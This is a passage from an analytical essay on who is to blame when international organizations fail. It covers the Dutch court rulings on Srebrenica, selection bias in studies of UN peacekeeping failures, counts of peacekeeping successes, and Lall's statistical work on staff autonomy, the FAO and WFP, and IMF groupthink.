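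Hasan Nuhanović, a Bosniac, worked as a UN interpreter at Dutchbat's base in Potočari, where thousands of refugees had gone after the town fell. The battalion let him stay because he had a UN pass, but on 13 July it made his younger brother leave. Their father was allowed to stay but chose to go with his son. Serb forces killed them both. In September 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable because the Dutch government had effective control over what Dutchbat did with the people on the base. By 13 July the UN's military operation had failed, and the government was taking part in decisions about the evacuation. The court added that one act can be attributed to both a state and the UN, so it did not have to decide whether the UN was also responsible.

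No court has decided who was responsible for the fall of Srebrenica. The Mothers of Srebrenica, an association of victims' relatives, sued both the UN and the Netherlands. The Dutch courts dismissed the claim against the UN because the Charter and a 1946 convention give it immunity from national courts. The relatives then went to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that immunity should not apply when the UN was accused of failing to prevent genocide and the victims had nowhere else to bring their claim. The court rejected the complaint in June 2013. It reasoned that letting national courts judge operations the Security Council had authorized under Chapter VII would allow individual states to interfere with the Council's work. The court found only that the Netherlands had not violated the relatives' rights by refusing to hear the claim, not that the UN had behaved properly.

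The case against the Netherlands ended in the Dutch Supreme Court in July 2019. The court found the state liable only for Dutchbat's wrongful decision to let the roughly 350 men inside the base leave with the others on the afternoon of 13 July, without offering them the choice of staying. Dutchbat knew by then that Serb soldiers were separating men from women and that the men were in real danger. The court held that the state must pay 10 per cent of the relatives' losses.

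The 10 per cent is the court's estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if Dutchbat had let them stay. The judges thought this chance small but not negligible. The Serbs might have searched the base and taken the men by force, and the peacekeepers had few weapons and no prospect of help. For 350 men, 10 per cent corresponds to about 35 expected survivors. An appeal court had estimated the chance at 30 per cent in 2017, or about 105 survivors. The later figure was lower because the judges were less hopeful about what the Serbs would have done, not because they judged Dutchbat's conduct less harshly.

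The judgment covered only these 350 men, about 5 per cent of the dead, and did not assign the Netherlands a tenth of the blame for Srebrenica as a whole. The judges did not divide fault among the states that refused troops in 1993, the officers who turned down air support and the UN, which was immune. Their percentage did not reduce anyone else's liability either. The Serb commanders who had the men shot are fully responsible for all 350 deaths, whatever the men's chances of survival would have been on the base.

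## Do studies that start from failures mislead?

Researchers study Rwanda and Srebrenica because both ended in massacre. Political scientists call choosing cases by their outcome "selection on the dependent variable", the dependent variable being whatever the researcher wants to explain. In both places UN officials were attached to impartiality and reluctant to use force. But UN missions in Namibia, Mozambique and El Salvador followed the same principles and succeeded, so the two failures alone are not enough to conclude that this outlook makes missions fail.

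Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Several scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all grown fast while doing so. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions that strike fairly often) to 4 (unions that are illegal or wholly under government control, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Many countries had repressed labour and stayed poor, but the scholars had not looked at them. Geddes did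 not claim to have disproved the theory, since an analysis that allowed for other causes of growth might still find an effect.

Historical arguments with several steps have the same weakness. Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military threats help trigger revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol thought made revolution possible. She found seven cases in which a country lost a war, along with territory or control of its borders, but had no revolution within twenty years. Only Bolivia's 1952 revolution followed such a defeat, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without one.

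A researcher can also select on the outcome by accident. Specialists on East Asia chose the region they knew, but growth there was unusually high, so they had in effect chosen fast growers. Someone who picks UN missions for the quality of their records in effect chooses failures, because the UN opened its files on Rwanda and Srebrenica only after the disasters. Its successful mission in Mozambique had no equivalent of the Carlsson inquiry into Rwanda.

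### One hundred invented missions

Suppose the UN has run 100 missions and 40 of them failed. A researcher reads the files on all 40 failures and finds a rule-bound culture in 32 of them, or 80 per cent. To find out whether that culture has any connection with failure, the researcher would also have to read the files on the 60 successes.

| Successes with a rule-bound culture | Failure rate with the culture | Failure rate without it |
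|---|---|---|
| 48 of 60 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 18 of 60 | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| 57 of 60 | 32 of 89 (36%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

If 48 of the successes had the culture, it was equally common among successes and failures and doesn't help predict which missions will fail. If only 18 had it, rule-bound missions failed four times as often as the rest. If 57 had it, missions without the culture failed twice as often as those with it, and the rules may have protected the missions that followed them. The 40 failures look identical in all three cases, so the researcher can't tell which row is true by reading their files more closely or by finding ten more failures to read.

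### What a failure can still show

Failures alone can test the claim that something is necessary for failure. For example, the eight failures without a rule-bound culture refute the claim that missions fail only when their staff are rule-bound. To test the claim that such a culture always leads to failure, one needs the missions that had it, including any that succeeded. Barnett and Finnemore made neither claim, and they allow that culture can also produce good behaviour. But one can't tell from their list of failures how often the habits they describe do harm.

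A close study of a failure can also show how it happened. Researchers can learn, without studying successful missions, that the Secretariat left reinforcement off the list of options it gave the Security Council on 14 April 1994. Geddes thinks such studies are ideal for working out how events come about and for finding possible causes, though she denies that they can test the theories they suggest. She also allows that comparing failures can explain the differences among them. For instance, comparing Rwanda with Bosnia might explain why UN officials kept the larger troop estimate from the Council in one case and not in the other, but it would not explain why both missions failed.

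In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney discuss why selection bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalize, such as those who care only about Srebrenica. One good reason is that blaming the fall of Srebrenica on impartiality implies that things would probably have gone better without it, and missions whose staff were just as impartial are some of the best evidence on that point.

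Choosing missions at random is the usual remedy, but it works poorly for a researcher who has time to study only two. If the candidates are one success, one partial success and one failure, two of the three possible pairs leave out either the success or the failure. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, reports a common complaint that the published guidelines for choosing cases are impossibly difficult to follow in practice. A reasonable compromise is to study a few failures closely and then check more successes, much more briefly, for the suspected cause. The researcher can also break a mission into decisions and include those that had the opposite outcome. At Srebrenica, for example, a researcher can ask why UN headquarters in Sarajevo turned down the early Dutch requests for aircraft but supported a later one.

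### Organizations with hardly any staff

Political scientists who study how well international organizations perform also criticize Barnett and Finnemore's framework because some organizations have hardly any bureaucracy. A survey of regional economic organizations found that some had no meaningful secretariat, and that the staff of the others had very few resources and little discretion. If one of these bodies fails, the habits of its staff are unlikely to be the reason. Culture could still explain failures at the UN and the World Bank, which have large staffs. A useful test would be to compare bodies that lack a proper secretariat with well-staffed organizations that have similar tasks. If both defeated their own aims equally often, bureaucratic culture would look much less important.

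Barnett and Finnemore also do little to explain why some organizations develop pathologies and others do not. This is closely related to case selection, because someone who studies only dysfunctional organizations never has to explain a healthy one. They partly answer this criticism by naming conditions, such as a vague mission, that should make pathologies worse, but they do not compare organizations that met these conditions with organizations that did not.

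Finally, the critics complain that the framework plays down the power of states. They cite the IMF, whose powerful shareholders press it to lend without strictly enforcing the conditions, and the World Bank, whose members have given it conflicting environmental tasks that it finds hard to carry out. The complaint is fair about emphasis, since most of Barnett and Finnemore's examples concern staff, but less fair about the theory, which includes conflicting tasks from governments as one source of a bad culture. The World Bank example could therefore support either side.

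### Famous vetoes and ignored warnings

The evidence for the state explanation has the same problem. Its defenders begin with cases such as the American resistance to a stronger force in Rwanda, or the Council's choice of the "light option" for the Bosnian safe areas, and conclude that missions fail because governments deny them resources. To support that conclusion, they too need to look at missions that succeeded.

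In *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, Legatis (2011) interviewed Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University and a leading researcher on peacekeeping. She said that UN missions generally lack money and staff and have ambiguous mandates, but that peacekeeping still halves the risk of a return to war. If governments keep nearly every mission short of money and soldiers, then shortages, like the rule-bound culture in the first row of the table, will appear in almost any failure investigated, and in the successes too. Some missions may be much shorter of troops than others, however, and that difference could still matter.

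Vetoes are also easier to remember when something terrible follows. A list of vetoes that came before massacres leaves out the vetoes after which the fighting died down, as well as massacres in places where no government had objected to anything.

Hindsight also distorts the evidence about warnings. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Dallaire's cable of January 1994 astonishes readers who know that its warning about the Belgian peacekeepers came true, but Dallaire himself was not sure he could trust the informant.

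Suppose a headquarters receives 50 specific, alarming warnings in a year, and four come true. Investigators who start from a massacre will search the files for the warning that predicted it and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. The officials, however, had all 50 warnings to consider, and each had about an 8 per cent chance of being right. That may be too low to justify sending soldiers to raid an arms cache, but it is surely high enough to justify telling the Council, which takes very little effort. The fact that the right warning stands out only in hindsight is therefore a better excuse for the officials' failure to foresee the genocide in Rwanda than for their silence towards the Council.

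Hindsight also affects what diplomats say when they defend or criticise their own governments. Keating may be right that the UN's human rights report of August 1993 would have convinced the Council that the force was too small. But he was speaking twenty years after the genocide, about how he would have read a report that described genocide only as a possibility.

An investigator can reduce the bias by reading every warning that reached headquarters in a given month, not just those from the country where the massacre happened. The peacekeeping department had seventeen operations to run, according to Riza, so the investigator should have plenty of warnings to compare. Better still, the investigator could remove the names and places from the warnings and ask experienced officers which ones they would have passed on.

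### Counting the successes

Fortna and Howard (2008), in *Pitfalls and Prospects in the Peacekeeping Literature*, found that most writing about peacekeeping in the 1990s concentrated on its disasters. The UN began 20 missions between 1988 and 1993, more than in the previous four decades. Several did well, but books had titles like *Why Peacekeeping Fails* and *Peacekeeping Fiascoes of the 1990s*, and only two works focused mainly on comparing successes.

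A study's end date can mislead in the same way. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who followed Chilean inflation from 1930 to 1961 and suggested that countries eventually learn to control it. Inflation happened to be low in the last two years he studied, but it soon rose again. A history of UN peacekeeping that ended in 1998 would have the opposite problem, since the UN had started only one large mission in the previous five years. It started four in 1999, including missions in Sierra Leone and East Timor that researchers now count as successes.

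Researchers differ on how often peacekeeping fails. *Peacekeeping Works* (Dorn and Collins, 2020) describes two early counts. Duane Bratt examined 39 missions up to 1995 and judged them by whether they carried out their mandates, helped to resolve the conflict, contained it and limited casualties. By this fairly harsh standard, successes only slightly outnumbered failures. Ten years later Darya Pushkina applied similar criteria to 17 operations with armed troops and counted 10 full or partial successes and seven failures. Lise Howard, a political scientist at Georgetown University, gave a higher success rate in an interview with UN Geneva, *Does UN Peacekeeping Work* (2022), saying that peacekeepers had succeeded in two thirds of the missions completed since the Cold War. The Conversation's *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think* puts the count at 11 of the 16 conflicts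 in which the UN had completed a complex mission. None of the 11 countries had returned to civil war.

These figures make it hard to argue that UN peacekeeping normally fails, but they have two problems. First, Howard's figure covers only completed missions, so a mission that drags on for years because war would resume if it left does not count as a failure. In 2022 the UN's four largest missions, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, Mali and South Sudan, were all still running. If all four eventually counted as failures, the success rate would fall from 69 per cent to 55 per cent. Second, a mission succeeds partly by carrying out its mandate, and the governments that write the mandate can make success easier by asking for less.

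A success rate also doesn't show that the peacekeepers caused the success, because some of the wars might have stayed over without them. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna therefore compared civil wars where peacekeepers arrived after a ceasefire with those where none came. She first studied where peacekeepers tend to go, so she could account for it in her statistics. She then interviewed government and rebel leaders, in places with and without peacekeepers, to learn how a mission changes their decisions. She estimated that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war, and several studies with other data and methods also found a large effect.

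A simple comparison of countries with and without peacekeepers would be misleading if the UN went only where peace was likely to last anyway. At least one study argues that the UN does choose promising cases, but Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to the most difficult ones. If she is right, the comparison makes peacekeepers look less useful than they are.

She also found no strong difference between the effects of missions under Chapter VI and Chapter VII of the UN Charter. She argues that peacekeepers mostly work by applying political and economic pressure, helping each side signal its intentions and keeping accidents from escalating, none of which needs much force. Her finding counts against blaming failures in general on the Council's weak mandates. It applies less to Rwanda, where the peacekeepers needed force to stop killers who had no interest in signalling peaceful intentions.

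Rwanda and Bosnia may be poor guides to peacekeeping as a whole. Fortna and Howard report that peacekeepers are much better at preserving a peace than at ending an ongoing war. When the Council declared Srebrenica safe in 1993, there was no peace in Bosnia to preserve, and in Rwanda the peace collapsed within hours of the president's death. The missions that people argue about most were therefore attempting, or suddenly faced, a task peacekeepers do badly. Governments decided to send them, which gives the state explanation some support, though officials could have advised against it more firmly. Officials became more willing to do so after a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reviewed UN peacekeeping in 2000. The review left headquarters with a new sense that it could refuse missions it considered underfunded or badly designed.

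The evidence that peacekeeping works seemed strong enough for Walter, Howard and Fortna to propose, in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), that researchers ask how, when and why it works instead of whether it does. They wanted studies of particular practices, mandates and mixtures of personnel. Anyone trying to divide blame between staff and governments needs the same studies.

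Howard had already tried something similar in *UN Peacekeeping in Civil Wars* (2008). She compared completed UN missions that were as similar as possible, and counted one as a success if it carried out its mandate and the country's own institutions could function after it left. She concluded that success has three necessary sources. One is "organizational learning" in the field, meaning that the mission gets better at gathering and sharing information, dealing with local people, coordinating its units and providing leadership. This is good evidence that what staff do matters, and it fits Barnett and Finnemore's point that an organization's culture can help it. But this learning takes place in the mission, whereas the habits Barnett criticized over Rwanda were those of headquarters in New York. Hindsight is a danger here too, because a mission that ended well is likely to look well led.

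The counts of successes and failures do not show how rule-bound each mission's staff were or how generously governments supported the mission. Even if they did, differences in the difficulty of missions could create a misleading link between culture and failure. In the second row of the table, rule-bound missions failed 64 per cent of the time and the others 16 per cent. Suppose that headquarters imposed strict rules mainly on dangerous missions, so that 40 of the 50 rule-bound missions were in hard wars, compared with 10 of the 50 others. Suppose also that 80 per cent of missions in hard wars failed, regardless of culture, and that no other missions did. Then 32 rule-bound missions (64 per cent) and eight of the others (16 per cent) would fail, matching the table even though the culture did no harm.

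Sixteen completed missions may also be too few to separate the two explanations. If all five failures had rigid staff and stingy governments, and all 11 successes had neither, the record would be consistent with blaming the staff entirely, the governments entirely, or both in any proportion. A researcher would need missions with only one of these problems, such as one with rigid staff but generous governments. Rwanda had both, so studying it further will not provide that comparison.

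## What do comparisons across many organizations show?

To find out whether staff or governments usually do more harm, researchers can compare how well many organizations perform when their staff have more or less freedom from governments. The political scientist Ranjit Lall has done this twice. *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compared 53 organizations using ratings from five governments. *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) added a sixth set of ratings, several more years and one more organization. Both times he concluded that interference by governments is a bigger obstacle than misconduct by staff. His data include successes as well as failures, so they avoid the bias of studies that look only at disasters.

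### Why governments might spoil what they created

Lall thinks that in international organizations, member governments are more likely to misbehave than the organization's staff. This differs from the usual worry about delegation, which is that the agent (here, the staff) will pursue its own ends at the expense of the principal (the governments). Governments found an organization because they share some aim, such as ending hunger. Later, circumstances change unexpectedly, and each government finds reasons to use the organization for its own purposes. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that seemed best when people made it no longer appeals to them when they have to carry it out. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep to the organization's rules.

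Staff have ambitions too, but Lall argues that these do less harm. Officials who want a bigger budget are more likely to get it if donors think the organization works well, and many officials took the job because they believe in the organization's mission. The budget argument is the weaker of the two, since officials can also win a bigger budget by making a failing programme look successful.

Organizations whose staff have more freedom should perform better if governments are the main problem, and worse if self-serving staff are.

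### How Lall measured performance and freedom

Lall measured performance using evaluations from six sources, which donors publish to help them decide where to send aid. Five of the sources were the aid agencies of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the sixth was MOPAN, a network of 18 donor countries. The evaluators consulted governments, charities, businesses and the organizations' own officials to varying degrees, and checked what they heard against audits, accounts and other data. They produced 421 sets of ratings between 2008 and 2018.

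The evaluations contain 51 indicators of how well an organization delivers results, manages money, plans its work and learns from experience. Lall used principal component analysis to combine each evaluation's indicators into a single index, on which zero is average. The technique weights the indicators so that the index captures as much of the variation among organizations as possible. The World Bank ranked highest, followed by a small infrastructure investor called the Private Infrastructure Development Group, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the International Finance Corporation. UNESCO, the Commonwealth Secretariat and three UN bodies for industry, trade and disaster risk ranked lowest.

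He also had to distinguish the freedom staff have in practice (their de facto policy autonomy) from the freedom the founding treaty and rules give them. He defines policy autonomy as officials' ability to decide which problems within their mandate to work on, and how, without interference from states. He surveyed senior officials, mostly in the office of each organization's head, and got answers from all 54 organizations. He combined their answers with financial records, then scored the written rules on the same seven points.

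| What Lall scored | Average in practice | Average on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose new policies or rules (yes = 1) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Staff draft the annual budget (yes = 1) | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Staff set the governing body's agenda (yes = 1) | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| The governing body decides by majority (1), supermajority (0.5) or unanimity (0) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Members have equal votes (yes = 1) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
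| Contributions from outside governments | 0.17 (share received) | 0.62 (allowed = 1) |
| Income the organization earns itself | 0.19 (share earned) | 0.45 (allowed = 1) |

Lall multiplied the two voting scores and added the other scores to the result, which gives a scale from 0 to 6. Organizations had less freedom in practice than under their formal rules, most clearly in voting. Almost half had a governing body that could decide by majority but worked by consensus, which in effect gives every government a veto.

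The two totals were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The measure may exaggerate the gap, because Lall gave an on-paper score of zero for any power the rules did not mention. An organization whose treaty does not specify who drafts the budget scores zero for that power even if everyone always expected the staff to do it. In the 2017 data the correlation was 0.35, though with so few organizations this could have been chance.

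Another limitation of the survey is that it asks whether staff propose new policies, but not what they leave out. A secretariat that proposes only what a powerful government will accept, like the one in Malis and colleagues' lending model, would truthfully answer yes and score as autonomous.

### How strong is the relationship?

Lall's main statistical model is a linear regression, which estimates how much performance changes with each factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form, it is

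performance = *a* + *b*₁ × (autonomy in practice) + *b*₂ × (autonomy on paper) + *b*₃ × (number of members) + *b*₄ × (disagreement among members) + *b*₅ × (number of policy areas) + error.

Lall measured every explanatory variable a year before the rating, using votes in the UN General Assembly to measure disagreement among members. The main regression covers 293 observations, each for one organization in one year, and allows for correlation between ratings of the same organization in different years.

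The estimate of *b*₁ is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.11, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate of *b*₂ is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lall illustrates these results with an organization at the 50th percentile for performance. If it moved up the autonomy scale by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely organizations differ (here about one point), it would rise to the 74th percentile. The same increase in autonomy on paper would raise it only to the 52nd.

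Autonomy in practice went with better ratings in all six evaluations, so these results do not depend on one donor, though the Danish result was only marginally significant. Its coefficient was also positive for 48 of the 51 separate indicators, and statistically significant for 26 of them. In the earlier article, which had one round of ratings from each of five governments, the relationship was significant for all but the Danish ratings.

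The model explains only about 36 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, so organizations with similar autonomy often perform very differently. The sample also consists largely of bodies that spend aid money. It includes the IMF and the World Trade Organization but not the UN's peacekeeping department or the nuclear inspectorate. In addition, an official's account of how the budget is normally drafted is weak evidence of how much freedom staff have when a war breaks out.

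### Partners and hidden work

Treaties may not protect a staff's freedom, but in the 2023 book Lall identifies two sources of protection: partners outside member governments and work that governments find hard to monitor.

Partners such as charities, companies and other international bodies can lobby a government that interferes, embarrass it in public, or replace money that it withholds. They will only bother if they gain something from the organization, so Lall tried to separate real partnerships from ceremonial ones. He read the organizations' websites and calculated

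alliances = ln(number of partnerships + 1) × depth × breadth,

where depth is the share of partnerships that involve real joint work and breadth is the share of five kinds of partner that the organization has. As an invented example, an organization with 50 partnerships, 80 per cent of them substantive, and three of the five kinds of partner would score 3.93 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 1.9. That is close to the average in the sample. The logarithm means that the first ten partners add much more than the hundredth to the hundred-and-tenth.

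Governments can't easily steer work they can't see, which protects the staff who do it. Lall classes designing programmes, running field operations and allocating money as hard to monitor. Staff work closely with governments when they help states reach agreements, check whether states comply with them, and train officials, so he classes these tasks as easy to monitor.

| Factor | Associated change in autonomy (scale of 0 to 6) |
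|---|---|
| One standard deviation more alliances | +0.49 |
| Designs programmes | +1.23 |
| Runs field operations | +1.12 |
| Allocates money | +0.51 |
| Helps states reach agreements | −1.09 |
| Checks compliance | −0.37 (not significant) |
| Trains officials | −0.18 (not significant) |

In his 2017 article, Lall named technical complexity as the second source instead. He measured it by whether the staff did research and by how many senior managers had a graduate qualification in the organization's field. Both versions assume that officials are safer when they know things governments do not. Barnett and Finnemore worried about what officials would do with such knowledge.

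### Two food agencies in Rome

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) are a good pair to compare. Both are UN bodies in Rome that work on food security and have nearly every state as a member, and their rules give their staff similar freedom. But donors ranked the WFP 11th of the 54 organizations and the FAO 44th.

| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on paper (0 to 6) | 5.00 | 5.67 |
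| Autonomy in practice (0 to 6) | 1.22 | 3.53 |
| Average performance index | −0.84 | 0.81 |
| Administrative costs, share of spending | About 20% for most of its history | 7% on average |
| Partners' spending for each dollar the organization spends | $7 | $82 |

The two agencies are 2.31 points apart on autonomy in practice. With a coefficient of 0.69, the regression predicts a gap of about 1.6 in their performance ratings, close to the actual gap of 1.65.

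The 2023 book traces the FAO's loss of freedom to its first years. Governments founded the FAO in 1945 with a strong director-general and an executive committee of independent experts. In 1946 the first director-general, John Boyd Orr, proposed a World Food Board that would stabilize prices, hold an emergency reserve and send surplus food to countries that needed it. The United States feared that the board would lower the price of its agricultural exports, while Britain, which imported food, feared that it would raise prices. The two governments had the plan referred to a commission of states, which rejected it and recommended replacing the expert committee with a council of 18 governments. The experts objected that the council would serve its members' special interests, but the FAO's member states created it in 1947. Two years later the staff proposed a clearing house for surplus food, and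 the big producers blocked it.

This is good evidence for the state explanation because the staff thought of the missing option and proposed it, and specific governments refused it for reasons that are on record. Orr wrote in his memoirs that hungry people wanted bread and "were to be given statistics".

Developing countries later became the majority and used the FAO for their own ends, particularly to get technical assistance. Rich countries responded by freezing its budget and delaying their payments. By the time Lall did his interviews, committees of government delegates were writing most of the proposals that the rules require the director-general to write.

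Lall reports a different experience at the WFP, which the UN and the FAO set up in the early 1960s. During the Cold War, its staff pushed through food projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam although the United States, the largest donor, opposed them informally. In most of these cases Washington let the consensus stand because it expected to lose a majority vote, the reverse of staff staying quiet because they expect a veto.

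About 1,250 charities and other non-governmental organizations helped the WFP distribute its food, and some also defended it in their own countries. An official told Lall that lobbying by CARE and Save the Children had been instrumental in persuading the United States to accept the WFP buying food near the people who needed it instead of shipping American surpluses. By contrast, 58 per cent of the FAO's partnerships were purely symbolic.

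The two agencies are less closely matched than they look, though, because they do different work. The WFP can count the people it feeds, while the FAO gives advice and sets standards, and the effect of that work on hunger is hard to separate from the effects of harvests, wars and economic growth. Lall faults the FAO because the number of undernourished people barely changed over four decades, but the world's population grew enough that the undernourished share fell. An agency that buys and ships food in bulk will also have low administrative costs as a share of its spending, however well it is run.

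Some of the evidence on the FAO points to its staff. Lall attributes its lack of useful partners partly to its "bad name" as a territorial organization, citing an independent evaluation from 2007. If partners stayed away because the staff guarded their turf, the staff helped cause the weakness that let governments interfere. The officials who told Lall that member states dominated everything had no reason to mention this possibility.

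### Do the ratings reflect what donors like?

All six sets of ratings come from rich donor countries, which may prefer organizations that do what donors want. Lall replies that the ratings agree fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.49 between the indices, so they do not seem to reflect each government's particular foreign policy. He adds that if donors did favour organizations they controlled, they would give lower ratings to autonomous ones, which would hide the relationship he found rather than create it.

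The first reply is good evidence against national bias but not against preferences that all donors share. The evaluations also agree partly because Danish and Dutch evaluators used the British evaluation as a source, and most of the national evaluations drew on MOPAN's surveys. Lall's 2017 article gives a better reply by comparing the five governments' ratings with MOPAN's surveys of people in developing countries. The correlations averaged 0.44, and three of the five were statistically significant.

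The second reply depends on donors losing control whenever an organization gains autonomy, but Lall's scale measures freedom from member states in general, so donors can still have plenty of influence over an organization that scores well. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, one of the highest-rated organizations, reserves seats for major donors and weights its votes. Weighted voting lowers its score by a point at most, while development banks gain points for earning interest on their loans. If donors also like banks because loans produce results that are easy to count, autonomy scores and ratings could rise together even if autonomy did not improve performance.

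Lall checked for some of this by controlling for economic development work, membership of the World Bank Group and income, among other things, and the relationship remained. Shared tastes therefore probably do not explain all of it, though they may well explain some.

### Does good performance produce autonomy?

Lall expects governments to leave successful organizations alone and interfere with failing ones, and his history of the FAO contains an example. In the early 1970s the UN Development Programme, then one of the FAO's main sources of money outside its members' contributions, began to direct its funds elsewhere, which many people saw as a sign of dissatisfaction with the FAO's work. The share of the FAO's contributions that came from sources other than member governments fell from 62 per cent in the first half of the 1970s to 35 per cent in the second half of the 1980s.

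To separate the effect of autonomy on performance from the reverse effect, Lall estimated both together in two stages. He first predicted each organization's autonomy from its partnerships, its tasks and a few other characteristics. He then tested whether organizations with higher predicted autonomy had better ratings. The prediction excludes any autonomy that governments granted as a reward for good work, so a positive result should show the effect of autonomy on performance. He used the same method to test whether performance affects autonomy.

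The effect of autonomy grew, with an increase of one standard deviation now taking a middling organization to the 86th percentile for performance instead of the 74th. Performance also seemed to increase autonomy, but this result was significant in only eight of 21 versions of the model. The effect of autonomy is therefore more consistent, but it is smaller on Lall's own averages. One standard deviation more autonomy raises performance by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, while the same increase in performance raises autonomy by about 1.1. Lall nevertheless concludes that autonomy has the stronger effect.

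The method also works only if partnerships and tasks affect performance solely through autonomy, which is hard to believe. The WFP's partners hand out its food, so they would improve its results even if no government interfered. Lall acknowledged this in the 2017 article and relied there on technical complexity alone, though he admitted that he could not rule out a direct effect from that either. In the book he repeated the analysis without partnerships, and the results still supported his argument. But the tasks remain a problem, because an organization that allocates money may please evaluators simply by having results to show them.

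Freedom and good performance seem to go together and probably reinforce each other. The statistics cannot establish how much each affects the other. The history of the two food agencies is more persuasive on that point, because governments blocked Orr's plans before the FAO had a track record, so they could not have been reacting to poor performance.

### Self-serving staff are not the same as a bad culture

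Lall groups Barnett and Finnemore with economists who think officials pursue budgets and influence. He calls both views "rogue-agency" theories and says they imply that autonomous organizations will perform worse. This is a reasonable reading of the economists, although Lall conceded in a footnote to the accepted manuscript that many applications of principal-agent theory predict only that autonomy may lead to outcomes states do not want or expect, for better or worse. The published article omits the footnote.

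It fits Barnett and Finnemore less well. The officials they describe often follow a rule because they think it is right. Barnett and Finnemore also think culture can do good, so they need not predict that autonomy is harmful on average. To test their claim, a researcher would have to measure culture, for example by checking whether staff apply one rule to unlike cases or keep bad news from their superiors. Lall did not include culture, and in his book he lists it among the factors that are hard to measure objectively and precisely.

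Lall measured how free the staff were and how well the organization did, but not interference or misconduct, so his regression gives only the net effect of freedom. Suppose that more freedom raises an organization's rating by 3 points because governments can no longer divert its programmes, but lowers it by 2 points because nobody outside corrects the staff's mistakes. The regression would show a gain of 1 point. That would support Lall's claim that governments are the greater danger on average, even though the staff would still be doing two-thirds as much damage as governments.

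Culture could even explain the link between autonomy and performance. *Making International Institutions Work* (2024), a mostly admiring review of the book, points out that officials build the partnerships that protect them, but that the statistical analysis leaves out differences among bureaucracies. Some staffs defend their freedom energetically, while others are resigned. The review cites research by Bayerlein, Knill and Steinebach, which finds that secretariats have different working styles and vary in how readily they look for outside support. An ambitious staff with a strong sense of purpose might both win its freedom and do good work, and part of the effect that Lall attributes to autonomy would then be due to culture. The review also raises the question of why some bureaucracies use their freedom well while others with about as much of it do not.

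### Favourable loans and groupthink at the lending institutions

Studies of the World Bank and the IMF can look at interference and culture more directly. The best-known evidence of interference uses the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council. A country's vote matters more to the great powers during its two-year term, but winning the seat doesn't change its economic need for a loan. If temporary members get better treatment, politics is the likely reason.

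Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland published two studies of temporary members of the UN Security Council in 2009. In *Development Aid and International Politics*, they examined 157 countries between 1970 and 2004 and found that temporary members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans. In *Global Horse Trading*, they found that temporary members were also more likely to take part in IMF programmes. Their 2015 article, *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, covers up to 314 IMF arrangements between 1992 and 2008. Council members' loans had about 30 per cent fewer conditions.

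The findings are strong evidence that the interests of powerful shareholders affect lending, but they do not show how. The American government may have asked for the favours, or the staff may have guessed what it wanted, as in the model by Malis and colleagues. Political loans are also not necessarily bad ones. In *The Costs of Favoritism* (2013), Dreher, Klasen, Vreeland and Werker found that World Bank projects in Council members were generally no more likely than others to receive a poor rating afterwards, except in members with high short-term debt. Lall's theory requires interference to damage performance, and in this study it did so mainly where the borrower was already vulnerable.

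The strongest evidence about culture comes from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which in 2011 examined why the Fund had given so little warning of the global financial crisis. Its report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, covers 2004 to 2007 and blames a high degree of groupthink, meaning that a close-knit group of like-minded people stopped questioning their shared assumptions. Most of the Fund's economists believed a major crisis in a large, rich country was unlikely. Departments did not share what they knew, and staff worried about the consequences of contradicting their superiors.

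This is very close to what Barnett and Finnemore had described more than a decade earlier as insulation. The charge of bad culture is also stronger here than in the many cases where no one had pointed out the danger. In 2005 the Fund's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned publicly that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, but his warning had little influence on the Fund's regular assessments of its members.

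But the evaluators also found political constraints. Some staff felt that they could not be too critical of the largest shareholders, and the crisis began in the largest, the United States. An economist who praised American banks in 2006 may have believed what he wrote, or he may have felt unable to criticize them. The evaluation office, drawing on interviews and internal documents, thought the intellectual failure mattered more. The office is independent of the IMF's management but answers to an executive board that represents governments, so its criticism of the staff deserves a little caution.

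The two kinds of evidence concern different activities. Shareholders had something specific to gain from an easier loan to a Council member, but it is hard to see what any of them gained from not hearing about a crisis that would cost them trillions of dollars. Member governments may be the more likely cause when an organization grants favours, and staff culture the more likely cause when it overlooks a danger that everybody would have wanted to avoid. Donors' ratings would not reflect the second kind of failure very well. The IMF, for example, came 19th of the 54 organizations in Lall's overall ranking.

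### How fast peacekeepers arrive

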